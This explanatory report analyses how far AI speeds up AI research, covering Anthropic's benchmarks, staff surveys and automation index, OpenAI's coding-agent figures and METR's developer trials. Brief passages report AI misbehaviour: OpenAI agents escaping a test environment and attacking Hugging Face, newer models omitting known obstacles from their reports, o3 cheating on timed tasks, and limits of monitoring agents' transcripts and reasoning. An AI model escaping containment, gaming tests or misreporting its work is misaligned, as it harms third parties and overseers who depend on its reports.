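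On RE-Bench's logarithmic scale, Mythos Preview got nearly three times as far as the person, halving the running time 5.7 times to the person's two, but its raw speedup was 13 times as large. Anthropic doesn't report how long Claude's attempts took or give a result for a person who had a week. RE-Bench's experts gained more from extra hours than the agents of 2024 did, so a longer human attempt would probably close some of the gap, though it would have to improve a great deal to close all of it.

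Anthropic concludes that Claude has gone from "super helpful to superhuman" at this part of research. That seems fair for tuning code against a fixed target. But the test is private, so outsiders can't inspect the correctness checks, and METR caught o3 cheating most often on timed tasks with a visible target. A faster program that trains a slightly worse model could pass a loose check.

### An open problem with a score attached

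In the timed task, Claude doesn't have to decide what to investigate. In April 2026 Anthropic published a more demanding test, in which a team of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents worked in parallel, proposing and testing hypotheses and sharing their findings with each other.

The score has a floor, which is how well the weak supervisor does on its own, and a ceiling, which is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Agents and people alike tried to recover as much of the gap as possible:

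share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling in roughly a week, and the agents recovered 97%. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, the researchers would have reached 64.6% and the agents 79.4%. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or about $22 an hour. Two people work about 80 hours in an ordinary week, so the agents had perhaps ten times as much working time, though that time was cheap and they could work in parallel.

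Anthropic acknowledges that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The poor transfer is a serious limitation for a lab, which wants methods that work on the models it ships. The rubric probably explains much of the success, since the Claude agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested without any score wrote papers that the original researchers rejected. Agents seem to do much better research when someone has already worked out how to judge the answers, which is often a large part of the work.

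### Success in working sessions

Anthropic also tracks how well Claude does in its employees' ordinary Claude Code sessions, which it sorts into four levels of difficulty. Claude's success rate on open-ended problems, the hardest level, rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026, as judged by a separate Claude.

The obvious worry is that Claude is an easy marker of its own work. Suppose the judge passes every session that really succeeded and also a fraction f of those that failed. If the true success rate is p, then

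measured rate = p + f × (1 − p)

The measured success rate was 26% at the start of the six months, so f, the share of failed sessions that the judge counts as successes, can't have been above 26% then. It would have been that high only if every session had failed. If f stayed at 26%, a measured rate of 76% corresponds to a true rate of about 68%, so a judge that was equally lenient throughout can't explain the rise. A judge that became more lenient could explain part of it. This might happen without any change to the judge, because a better model's mistakes are harder to spot. Checking a sample of the sessions by hand some weeks later would help show how much of the rise is real.

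The sessions may also have changed. Anthropic warns that shifts in workload can cause short-term fluctuations. If an engineer who used to hand over a whole investigation now splits it into three, the success rate would rise with the same model. Such changes probably explain some of the 50-percentage-point rise, but it is hard to believe they explain all of it, particularly as Anthropic moved through several stronger models over the period.

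The 76% success rate also doesn't account for time. A session counts as a success whether the engineer spent five minutes or a whole afternoon checking the result, so calculating an uplift from the rate requires knowing how long the checking took and how long the engineer would have needed alone.

### Choosing the next step

Much of a researcher's day consists of small decisions about what to try next. To compare Claude's decisions with researchers', Anthropic used real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers and Claude investigated problems such as a training run that kept crashing or a model that scored badly on a benchmark. In each of 129 sessions, Anthropic found a moment when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It gave various Claude models the work up to that moment and had each propose a next step. Another Claude, which was also given the session's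 outcome, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

Suppose a run keeps crashing. The researcher suspects a memory shortage and spends two hours on it before finding a corrupted data file. A model that sees only the first part of the session suggests checking the data. The judge knows about the corrupted file and prefers the model's suggestion.

Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. With 129 moments, each figure has a sampling margin of error of about eight points either way, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

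Anthropic deliberately picked moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so the 64% doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better research judgement than they do. Anthropic acknowledges this. It also ran the same test on 127 other moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

These two results can be combined. If a fraction w of all such decisions are bad ones, the model beats the researcher in roughly

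64% × w + 20% × (1 − w)

of cases. This passes 50% only when w is above about 0.68. In other words, the model would give better advice overall only if researchers went astray in more than two thirds of their decisions, which is hardly likely. If they went astray in one decision out of ten, the model's suggestion would be the better one about a quarter of the time.

Hindsight distorts both figures, because the judge knows how the researcher's choice turned out but has to guess how the model's would have. The 64% is probably too high, because an untested alternative looks attractive when the researcher's choice visibly failed. The 20% is probably too low, because the alternative had to beat a choice known to have worked. The judge would also have had no reason to call the model's answer better if it suggested the same strong move as the researcher.

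The comparison between models is more useful because every model faced the same 129 moments. Anthropic treats the rise as an early sign that its models are getting better at the judgement calls in research. It makes sense for a stuck researcher to ask Claude for a second opinion, but the researchers in these sessions presumably didn't know they had taken a wrong turn. A researcher who asked at every step and always followed the answer would often replace a good plan with a worse one.

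### What research staff estimate

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees from across its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without any AI model. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should leave out much of the extra low-value work that inflates counts of merged code.

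An uplift of 4x means doing a 40-hour week's work in ten hours. One employee quoted by Anthropic described the models as implementing, testing and evaluating people's ideas about ten times faster than before. If that is right and everything else takes as long as it used to, the overall gain reaches 4x only if those activities used to fill about 33 hours of the week. Researchers do say that implementation is the slow part of their work, but that would have left only about seven hours for meetings, reading, thinking and helping colleagues. Some respondents may have had only their coding and experiments in mind.

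Anthropic expects that the true uplift in March was somewhat lower. It suggests that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition or their own biases, and it cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Staff estimates have still kept rising with newer models. The Indian Express reports that the autumn 2026 estimate was about 12x, double the estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

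People also disagree about how much a 4x staff uplift would speed up Anthropic as a whole. Anthropic has estimated that the uplift would need to be about ten times larger than it observes to double the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. Its author is very sceptical that doubling progress would take a 40-fold speed-up of each person's work, and guesses that around five-fold would be enough. He therefore thinks that if the 4x were real, Anthropic would already be moving nearly twice as fast, and he would expect very powerful AI much sooner than he otherwise does.

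In its next risk report, Anthropic said in August that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). This doesn't show which of the two estimates is right. It implies that the true uplift was below about 5x if Redwood's rate is right, but the uplift could be far higher if Anthropic's is.

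### METR's objections to an earlier survey

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic also drew on staff opinion to argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because Opus 4.6 and earlier models had saturated most of the tests it used to check this. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. Anthropic reported that no participant thought it could.

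For its May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR examined the survey questions and some unpublished evidence. It agreed that the risk was very low but thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate to show this.

One problem was that the lowest answer option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", covered too wide a range. Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 1% would have given the same result as sixteen who each thought it was 45%, though the two situations would call for very different precautions.

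The survey's wording may also have influenced employees' answers. Its title referred to ASL-4, Anthropic's name for a stricter level of precautions, and employees read at the start that their answers were a main input to deciding whether that level applied. The table with the crucial question covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered the wording a minor issue but thought it could have led employees to understate what the model could do.

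Five of the 16 had at first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. That may be true, and METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. But querying only the answers that suggest high risk can only reduce the number of such answers. One of the five never answered the question directly, and Anthropic's original report counted that person as a no. METR listed this as a significant issue and expected Anthropic to correct the report.

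METR's broadest objection applies to other staff surveys too. After running controlled experiments on developers, METR doubts that people can judge how AI affects their work, and it is even more doubtful that they can judge what a model they haven't used much could do with better tools. The March poll had eight times as many respondents, but a larger sample doesn't correct the error if most of them err in the same direction.

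METR also thought that Anthropic's survey question was too narrow because it asked only about full replacement of researchers. If AI did all of the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people still chose the direction of research, progress could become massively faster, but the survey wouldn't detect it.

METR was willing to call the risk very low because of evidence from outside the report. It had its own test results for Opus 4.6, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. For future surveys, METR recommended more respondents, neutral wording and an answer option such as "<1% chance". It also suggested that Anthropic track its research spending and how efficient its training methods are becoming. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not redact anything, and METR wants to limit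 Anthropic's veto right to redactions in future.

By November METR was more concerned. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### The R&D Automation Index

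In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index alongside figures on agent oversight and compute use. The index uses the scale that Epoch AI used to rate its own list of research tasks, with levels labelled AL0 to AL5. The August 2026 shares below come from Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, with the AL3 and lowest rows calculated by subtraction.

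| Level | Who does the work | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D |
|---|---|---|
| AL5 | AI works fully autonomously | None |
| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of the task under close human direction | Over 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | People work without AI or with limited help from it | Under 10% |

In February, Claude led less than 1% of the work. Testing whether cleaner mathematical text improves a model illustrates the difference between levels. At AL3 an engineer asks Claude for a filter, checks it, asks for the dataset, checks that, and so on. At AL4 the engineer asks Claude to find out whether cleaner text helps, then reviews its plan and its results. At AL5 Claude would notice that the model was weak at mathematics, then devise, test and deploy a fix without human involvement.

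Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to do the rating. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is a risk and that no standard method exists. The line between "collaborates" and "leads" is a matter of judgement, and over 64% of the work falls just below it, so a slightly generous rater could raise the headline figure considerably. But an equally generous rater should have found that Claude led more than 1% of the work in February, unless very little work was near the line then. Comparing the models' ratings with human ratings on a sample of Anthropic's records, similar to OpenAI's check of the PaperBench grader, would show how far to trust the 26%.

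The cut-off may also make progress look more abrupt than it was. If Claude could do most tasks with frequent direction in February and needed somewhat less direction in August, many tasks would have crossed the cut-off at about the same time. A 26-fold rise in the share doesn't mean that Claude does 26 times as much research.

The index is also a share, and has some of the same problems as the share of code. If Claude completely takes over 26 of a team's 100 units of work and nothing else changes, the team finishes in 74% of the time, a speed-up of 1.35 times. If the team instead does all 100 units as before and Claude leads 35 extra ones, Claude's share is still 26% (35 of 135), but the original work gets done no sooner. Anthropic's actual speed-up should also include whatever time Claude saves at AL3, where most of the work is.

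"Leads" implies that a person is supervising, and there is a lot of work to supervise. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. Automatic monitors check every action before it happens. A second system reviews the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of those reach a person. These safety checks are separate from engineers' review of the agents' results, but they give some idea of how little of the agents' work people can read.

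Anthropic plans to publish the figures regularly and to let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor them, with access comparable to its internal risk teams'. The evaluators could then rate some of the same records themselves, including work from February, when Claude supposedly led almost nothing.

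## OpenAI's figures on coding agents in its research organisation

In September 2026, the month Anthropic introduced its automation index, OpenAI released figures on how its researchers use coding agents and announced that it now had an "automated research intern". Most of the figures, dated 6 September, show how much the agents run and what kind of work they do. Only a few show whether the work succeeded, and OpenAI gives no estimate of uplift or acceleration.

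### The research intern

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set the company's goals for automated research in October 2025. He predicted an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028 (Jungco, 2026, *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*). OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the 2028 system as one that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

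OpenAI itself judged that it had met the goal, "according to our measurements", but it doesn't say which measurement it relied on or what success rate would count as a pass. The definition is also fairly easy to satisfy, because a system that has completed a handful of three-day tasks "can" do them, and "under human direction" allows any amount of steering. In March, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the planned system as an "autonomous" intern. OpenAI may therefore have softened the goal later by stressing human direction, though interns do normally work under direction.

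### Agent time, money and experiments

The table groups OpenAI's measures into inputs (the agent time and money spent on research), activity (what people and agents do with those inputs) and results.

| Measure | Finding | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runtime | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in mid-August | Input |
| Spending on running models | Over $600 a day for the median researcher, over $7,000 at the 90th percentile | Input |
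| Researchers running four or more agents at once | Rising | Input |
| Code contributed | Rising | Activity |
| Experiments per active experimenter | Record high in August | Activity |
| Agents' output by research phase | Up in every phase, with very little high-level planning | Activity |
| Questions in a main technical support channel | Falling | Indirect sign of results |
| Success rate by task length | Generally rising from January to July | Result |

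OpenAI got the 3.1 figure by converting the hours that all its agents ran into eight-hour days and dividing by the workdays of its research staff. Jungco calculates that this is 24.8 agent-hours for every eight hours of human work, or roughly one agent per person running day and night. Until June, the agents' total was smaller than the humans'. OpenAI measured only how long the agents ran, including any time spent pursuing wrong assumptions, although Kahn's article opens by describing the figure as more than three days of research output per human day.

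An agent-workday could be worth more or less than a human one. Assuming that directing the agents takes no time, researchers would get about 1.3 times as much done as they would alone if an agent-workday replaced a tenth of a human workday, and about 2.5 times as much if it replaced half. OpenAI doesn't publish the data needed to work out how much human work an agent-workday replaces.

OpenAI states the spending at API prices, the rates that outside customers pay, so its own costs are probably lower. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000 a year and $7,000 a day to $1.75 million. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Spending also rises when staff ask a more expensive model the same questions. OpenAI doesn't report the most useful comparison, which is whether people at the 90th percentile get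 more research done than the median user, who spends about a twelfth as much.

The number of people running four or more agents is similarly hard to interpret because the agent total includes subagents, which an agent starts by itself. An engineer who makes one request can reach four if the agent splits the job among three subagents.

OpenAI has tracked experiments per active experimenter since January 2025. The number has risen, and OpenAI notes that the rise is correlated with use of Codex but that its available compute has also grown significantly. A team with twice as many chips can run twice as many experiments without any help from agents. Dividing the number of experiments by compute would partly correct for this, though agents might encourage people to run more, smaller experiments.

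The August record also came at an unusual time. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training jobs and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. On 7 August, it restricted its Astra model further after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

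These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips and that total use fell by only about 2%. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, a company that restricts one model may use the chips for other projects, so overall AI progress need not slow. The number of experiments can therefore reach a record while some of the company's most advanced work is on hold, so it is a weak guide to the experiments' value.

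OpenAI also sorted the tokens (word fragments) its agents produced into Epoch AI's six phases of research. In January, most were for research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total. This is partly because planning takes few words. A decision to abandon a project may fit in one sentence, while the project's code runs to thousands of lines. But the low share is also consistent with OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

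The support figures come closer to showing a result. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team has stopped holding sessions to work on other improvements. Kahn overstates this by reporting that several teams stopped. Posts in one of the main support channels also fell, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel run by people. An engineer who gets an answer from an agent doesn't have to wait for a reply or take up a colleague's time. The drop shows that researchers ask each other for help less often, but it doesn't measure how often the agents' answers are right.

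### Success rates and interventions

OpenAI had an AI agent classify whether its researchers' requests to coding agents had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. The data come from a random 2% of conversations between January and July, according to a LessWrong discussion of the figures, *research acceleration the view inside openai*. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably makes the agents look better than they are, because open-ended tasks are harder to judge and to do. Success rates generally rose over the period in several length groups.

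On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the successes in the last six months involved at least one human intervention, so agents completed fewer than half of these tasks unaided, even if every task eventually succeeded. These tasks are also only about a day's work, while the definition of the intern includes tasks of a few days.

However, an agent that needs help can still save a lot of time. Suppose a task would take a researcher six hours. If the researcher spends 20 minutes correcting the agent and 40 minutes checking the result, the task takes one hour of their time, a sixfold uplift. OpenAI doesn't report how long the interventions lasted, and in some of them researchers may have been changing their minds rather than correcting the agent.

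OpenAI expects the overall pace of its research to rise more slowly than these figures, because compute and the tasks that are hardest to automate will become the bottlenecks. Kahn quotes an essay published the same day in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also expects progress to "increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring", because the written reasoning that OpenAI uses to check its models is becoming less reliable as evidence of what they intend.

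### Debugging OpenAI's own experiments

OpenAI also tests new models on problems from its own research before release. The main test uses the same 41 real bugs that OpenAI gave to GPT-5.5. In some tasks, the model has to find misbehaviour that OpenAI discovered in its own experiments, without a hint about what to look for. OpenAI treats debugging as an early indicator of research ability because it requires searching through large amounts of information but not building anything new. Bugs also waste compute and delay the testing of ideas.

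OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41 bugs, up from 50.5% for GPT-5.5 in April. With so few bugs, the sampling error is about 13 points either way, but an improvement of 27 points in five months is probably real. OpenAI still placed the score below its indicative threshold for High capability in AI self-improvement. It has dropped the test of 20 problems that had delayed projects, on which its best reported score was 5.8%, because it found that some of them could not be solved under the test conditions. The 5.8% therefore understated the models' ability.

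The other tests are closer to public benchmarks. In one, the agent has to write fast GPU-style programs for OpenAI's own chips. Another is a revised MLE-bench that replaces saturated competitions with newer ones. In PostTrainBench Lite, the agent has five hours and one GPU to improve a small open model, and it earns full marks if it matches the post-trained version.

Another test, NanoGPT, gives the agent one GPU and asks it to train a small language model to a set quality as quickly as possible. The score is

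score = (t_baseline − t_trial) / t_baseline

where t is the training time and results below zero count as zero. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means that it trains the model about 3.6 times as fast as the baseline. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI cautions that the task doesn't show that Astra could design and run training at frontier scale.

In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement, the first model it has deployed externally to reach that level, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The wording doesn't rule out that an unreleased model reached it earlier. GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach it. Both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This matters for uplift because researchers who can't rely on an agent's report have to spend longer checking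 what it did.

### Naam's reading of the success rates

The most prominent criticism of the view that AI is close to automating research uses OpenAI's figures. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, points out that OpenAI's agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time on tasks a person could do in under 15 minutes. He estimates that, averaged over January to July, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes, and that the results for July alone were similar.

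Naam compares this with what benchmarks would predict. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that METR's time horizon doubles with every five extra points on Epoch's capabilities index. By that rule, GPT-5.6 Sol should succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long as the horizon Naam found in OpenAI's data. GPT-6 Astra should do so on tasks of about 11 hours, 44 times as long. Naam concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks suggest, though he grants that the comparison isn't like-for-like.

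Researchers' familiarity with their own projects might account for a tenfold difference in task length, which would explain most of a 16-fold gap. This explanation holds only if OpenAI's classifier estimated how long the task would take an experienced colleague, which OpenAI doesn't specify.

A model's 80% horizon is also shorter than its 50% horizon, the figure in most headlines. If success falls with task length as steeply as METR's results suggest for Claude Mythos Preview, an 80% horizon of 15 minutes corresponds to a 50% horizon of about an hour.

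It is less clear that the horizon stayed flat. Naam's evidence is that July looked much like the seven-month average, which can't show a trend by itself. OpenAI reports that success rates generally rose. According to a reply in the LessWrong discussion, one of OpenAI's charts averages the whole period, so its numbers won't match those for any single month. Success with human help may also have improved while unaided success did not. OpenAI also says that researchers began to delegate higher-level and longer tasks over the year. If the requests within each length group also became harder, a better model could have the same success rate as an older one.

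Naam's horizon is also hard to reconcile with Astra's debugging score, since many of those bugs took researchers at least several hours. Most of the conversations probably involved older models, because Astra wasn't released until September. The bugs also have known fixes, and a researcher had already judged each one worth solving, whereas everyday requests may be vague or impossible. In another critique, Naam adjusts for impossible and badly described tasks and still estimates a horizon of about 16 minutes.

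By November the debate had shifted to whether short horizons would last. noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that Theo Jaffee agrees with Naam, because OpenAI's data show that AI has yet to fully automate even small research tasks. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees. He argues that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, yet by autumn 2026 one had solved a famous open problem in mathematics. He expects similar progress in AI research because it too has many easy gains for a persistent and capable system.

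Naam also expects superhuman results in mathematics, but he attributes them to how easily machines can check proofs, which gives a model unlimited practice with reliable feedback. Fixing a bug or speeding up training code offers similar feedback, but deciding whether an experiment was worth running usually doesn't. OpenAI's agents still do very little of that last kind of work.

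## Studies of developers working with and without AI

An experiment can measure uplift directly by having the same people do similar work with and without AI. In the best-known one, run by METR in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on a task when they could use AI, although they thought it had made them faster. A second trial, begun that August, suggested a speedup, but the result was unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Larger studies without random assignment have since found that programmers produce much more code with AI and somewhat more finished software.

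### METR's randomised trial

Most experiments before *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that AI helps. The paper cites two trials in which developers finished set exercises 21% and 56% faster with AI. In the second trial, the exercise was to write a very basic web server, which is unlike most programming work and probably similar to code the model had trained on. To test real work, Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code.

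Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, usually as tasks of up to two hours, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. For every task, developers submitted their work as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that another developer usually reviews before it is added to the project's code. They also reported how long they had worked on the task, including corrections after review.

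The developers had to list their tasks before the coin flip because AI can lead people to write longer code or split a job into more pull requests, which raises their output only on paper. With the tasks fixed, the trial could simply compare times:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Based on the raw averages, S was 34%, but the tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. After adjusting for this, Becker and colleagues estimated S at 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The table applies their results to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

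| Source | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, but they misjudged whether AI sped them up. Even after using it for the whole study, they believed they had worked 1.25 times as fast with AI, when the measured figure was 0.84, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for the same error would lower the median of 4x in Anthropic's March 2026 staff poll to about 2.7x, but nobody knows whether people misjudge newer tools by as much.

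Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, about how much more value they created with AI. METR's *Featured Research* reports a median answer of 1.4 to 2 times as much, but says there are reasons to doubt the size of the effect.

### Why AI slowed the developers down

The slowdown is surprising partly because the developers could ignore AI whenever it didn't help. They may have kept using it because they thought it was helping. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including this over-optimism. The other four were that the developers knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge that the developers relied on. One developer described having to keep a particular line of code for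 an odd case of backwards compatibility that was very hard to explain to the model.

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded the code and wrote the solution by hand. Screen recordings show that when developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible on the screen.

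Sixteen developers are too few to separate these causes confidently. The slowdown seemed larger on tasks the developers already knew how to do, and several found AI useful for unfamiliar work. One developer, who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points, such as when a programmer saves a change) for the first time, estimated that AI had saved about three hours.

Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to programmers in general, or to these same developers with better models. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, so people with far more practice might also have benefited from it, although the developers' results did not clearly improve over their first 30 to 50 hours with it.

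### The follow-up trial

METR's second trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. The design was nearly the same, but METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks that allowed AI (about 1.2 times as fast) and the new ones 4% less (about 1.04 times as fast). The confidence intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning group and from 15% less to 9% more for the new one, so both results are consistent with AI making no difference.

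METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than the trial measured. A growing share of developers didn't want to do half their work without AI, even for pay, so the trial missed some of the people who expected to gain the most. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

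Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. All ten take 38 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a speedup of 1.9 times. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the trial measures 18 hours either way and shows no effect.

The example relies on the developer's estimate, which the first trial gives some reason to doubt. The tasks that people held back probably benefited more than average, but perhaps not by a factor of ten. The developer might also never have spent 20 hours on the tenth task without AI, so finishing it may not be worth 18 hours of saved time.

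Some developers were also less likely to finish a task when they were randomly assigned to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they mostly gave up on long tasks, the no-AI tasks they finished would be too short on average, which would hide a speedup. Some also found it hard to report their time accurately because they worked on something else while an agent ran, so an hour of elapsed time might have required only ten minutes of their attention.

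METR concluded that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the new data were only very weak evidence of how much. The lower pay may also have made developers less willing to work without AI. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and trials that assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. That last design would stop developers from withholding particular tasks, but it would probably drive away even more heavy users of AI, and it would measure the effect less precisely.

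### Code that passes the tests

METR also checked whether projects would accept code that agents had written alone. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two of the projects in the first trial. Its code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff read 15 of the submissions, including four that had passed, and judged none ready to merge. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had inadequate documentation.

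The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to finish a passing submission and 42 minutes on average across all 15. The original developers took an average of 78 minutes per task. On these rough figures, an agent saves time only if writing its instructions and reading its code take less than 36 minutes in total. This helps explain why a model that could do much of the work didn't make people faster.

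For a larger review, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR recruited four maintainers (the people who decide which changes a project accepts) from three projects in SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark gives AI models real issues from open-source projects and scores their fixes with automated tests. The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests from five models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

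Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they approved 68%. METR then divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model whose code they approved on 34% of tasks scores 50%. On this scale, the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with automated tests. Even allowing for their inconsistency, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the code was badly written, some broke other parts of the project, and some didn't fix the problem.

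The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after a reviewer's comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents are incapable of writing acceptable code, and suspects that better instructions would solve many of the problems. The newest model in the review was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, so the rejection rate for current models may be quite different. METR found some evidence that approval by maintainers was rising more slowly than test scores, but it mostly disappeared when METR looked only at models that were the best available at release.

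### A company that tried to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineering productivity within a year. The company measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer and paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. The data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

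To estimate how much of the rise came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI hadn't changed. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been. Output rose about 12% when developers began using AI, and the rest of the gain built up as they used it more.

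Two stricter methods give gains of about 1.14x and 1.18x, neither clearly different from no effect. He and colleagues think these estimates are too low because they attribute the company-wide rise in early 2026 to general changes over time instead of to AI. The raw 2.09x, by contrast, includes the effect of anything else that changed at the company. Developers also chose when to adopt AI and how heavily to use it, so the true effect could differ noticeably from 1.46x.

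The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests developers weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces to hit a target for pull requests. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI, another case where the gain in output was far smaller than the AI-written share. He et al. couldn't measure how valuable the extra work was.

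The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests to review but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person commented fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84% of pull requests. The company did not undo a larger share of its changes, but that measure misses undiscovered bugs and code that will be hard to maintain.

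### From code to released software

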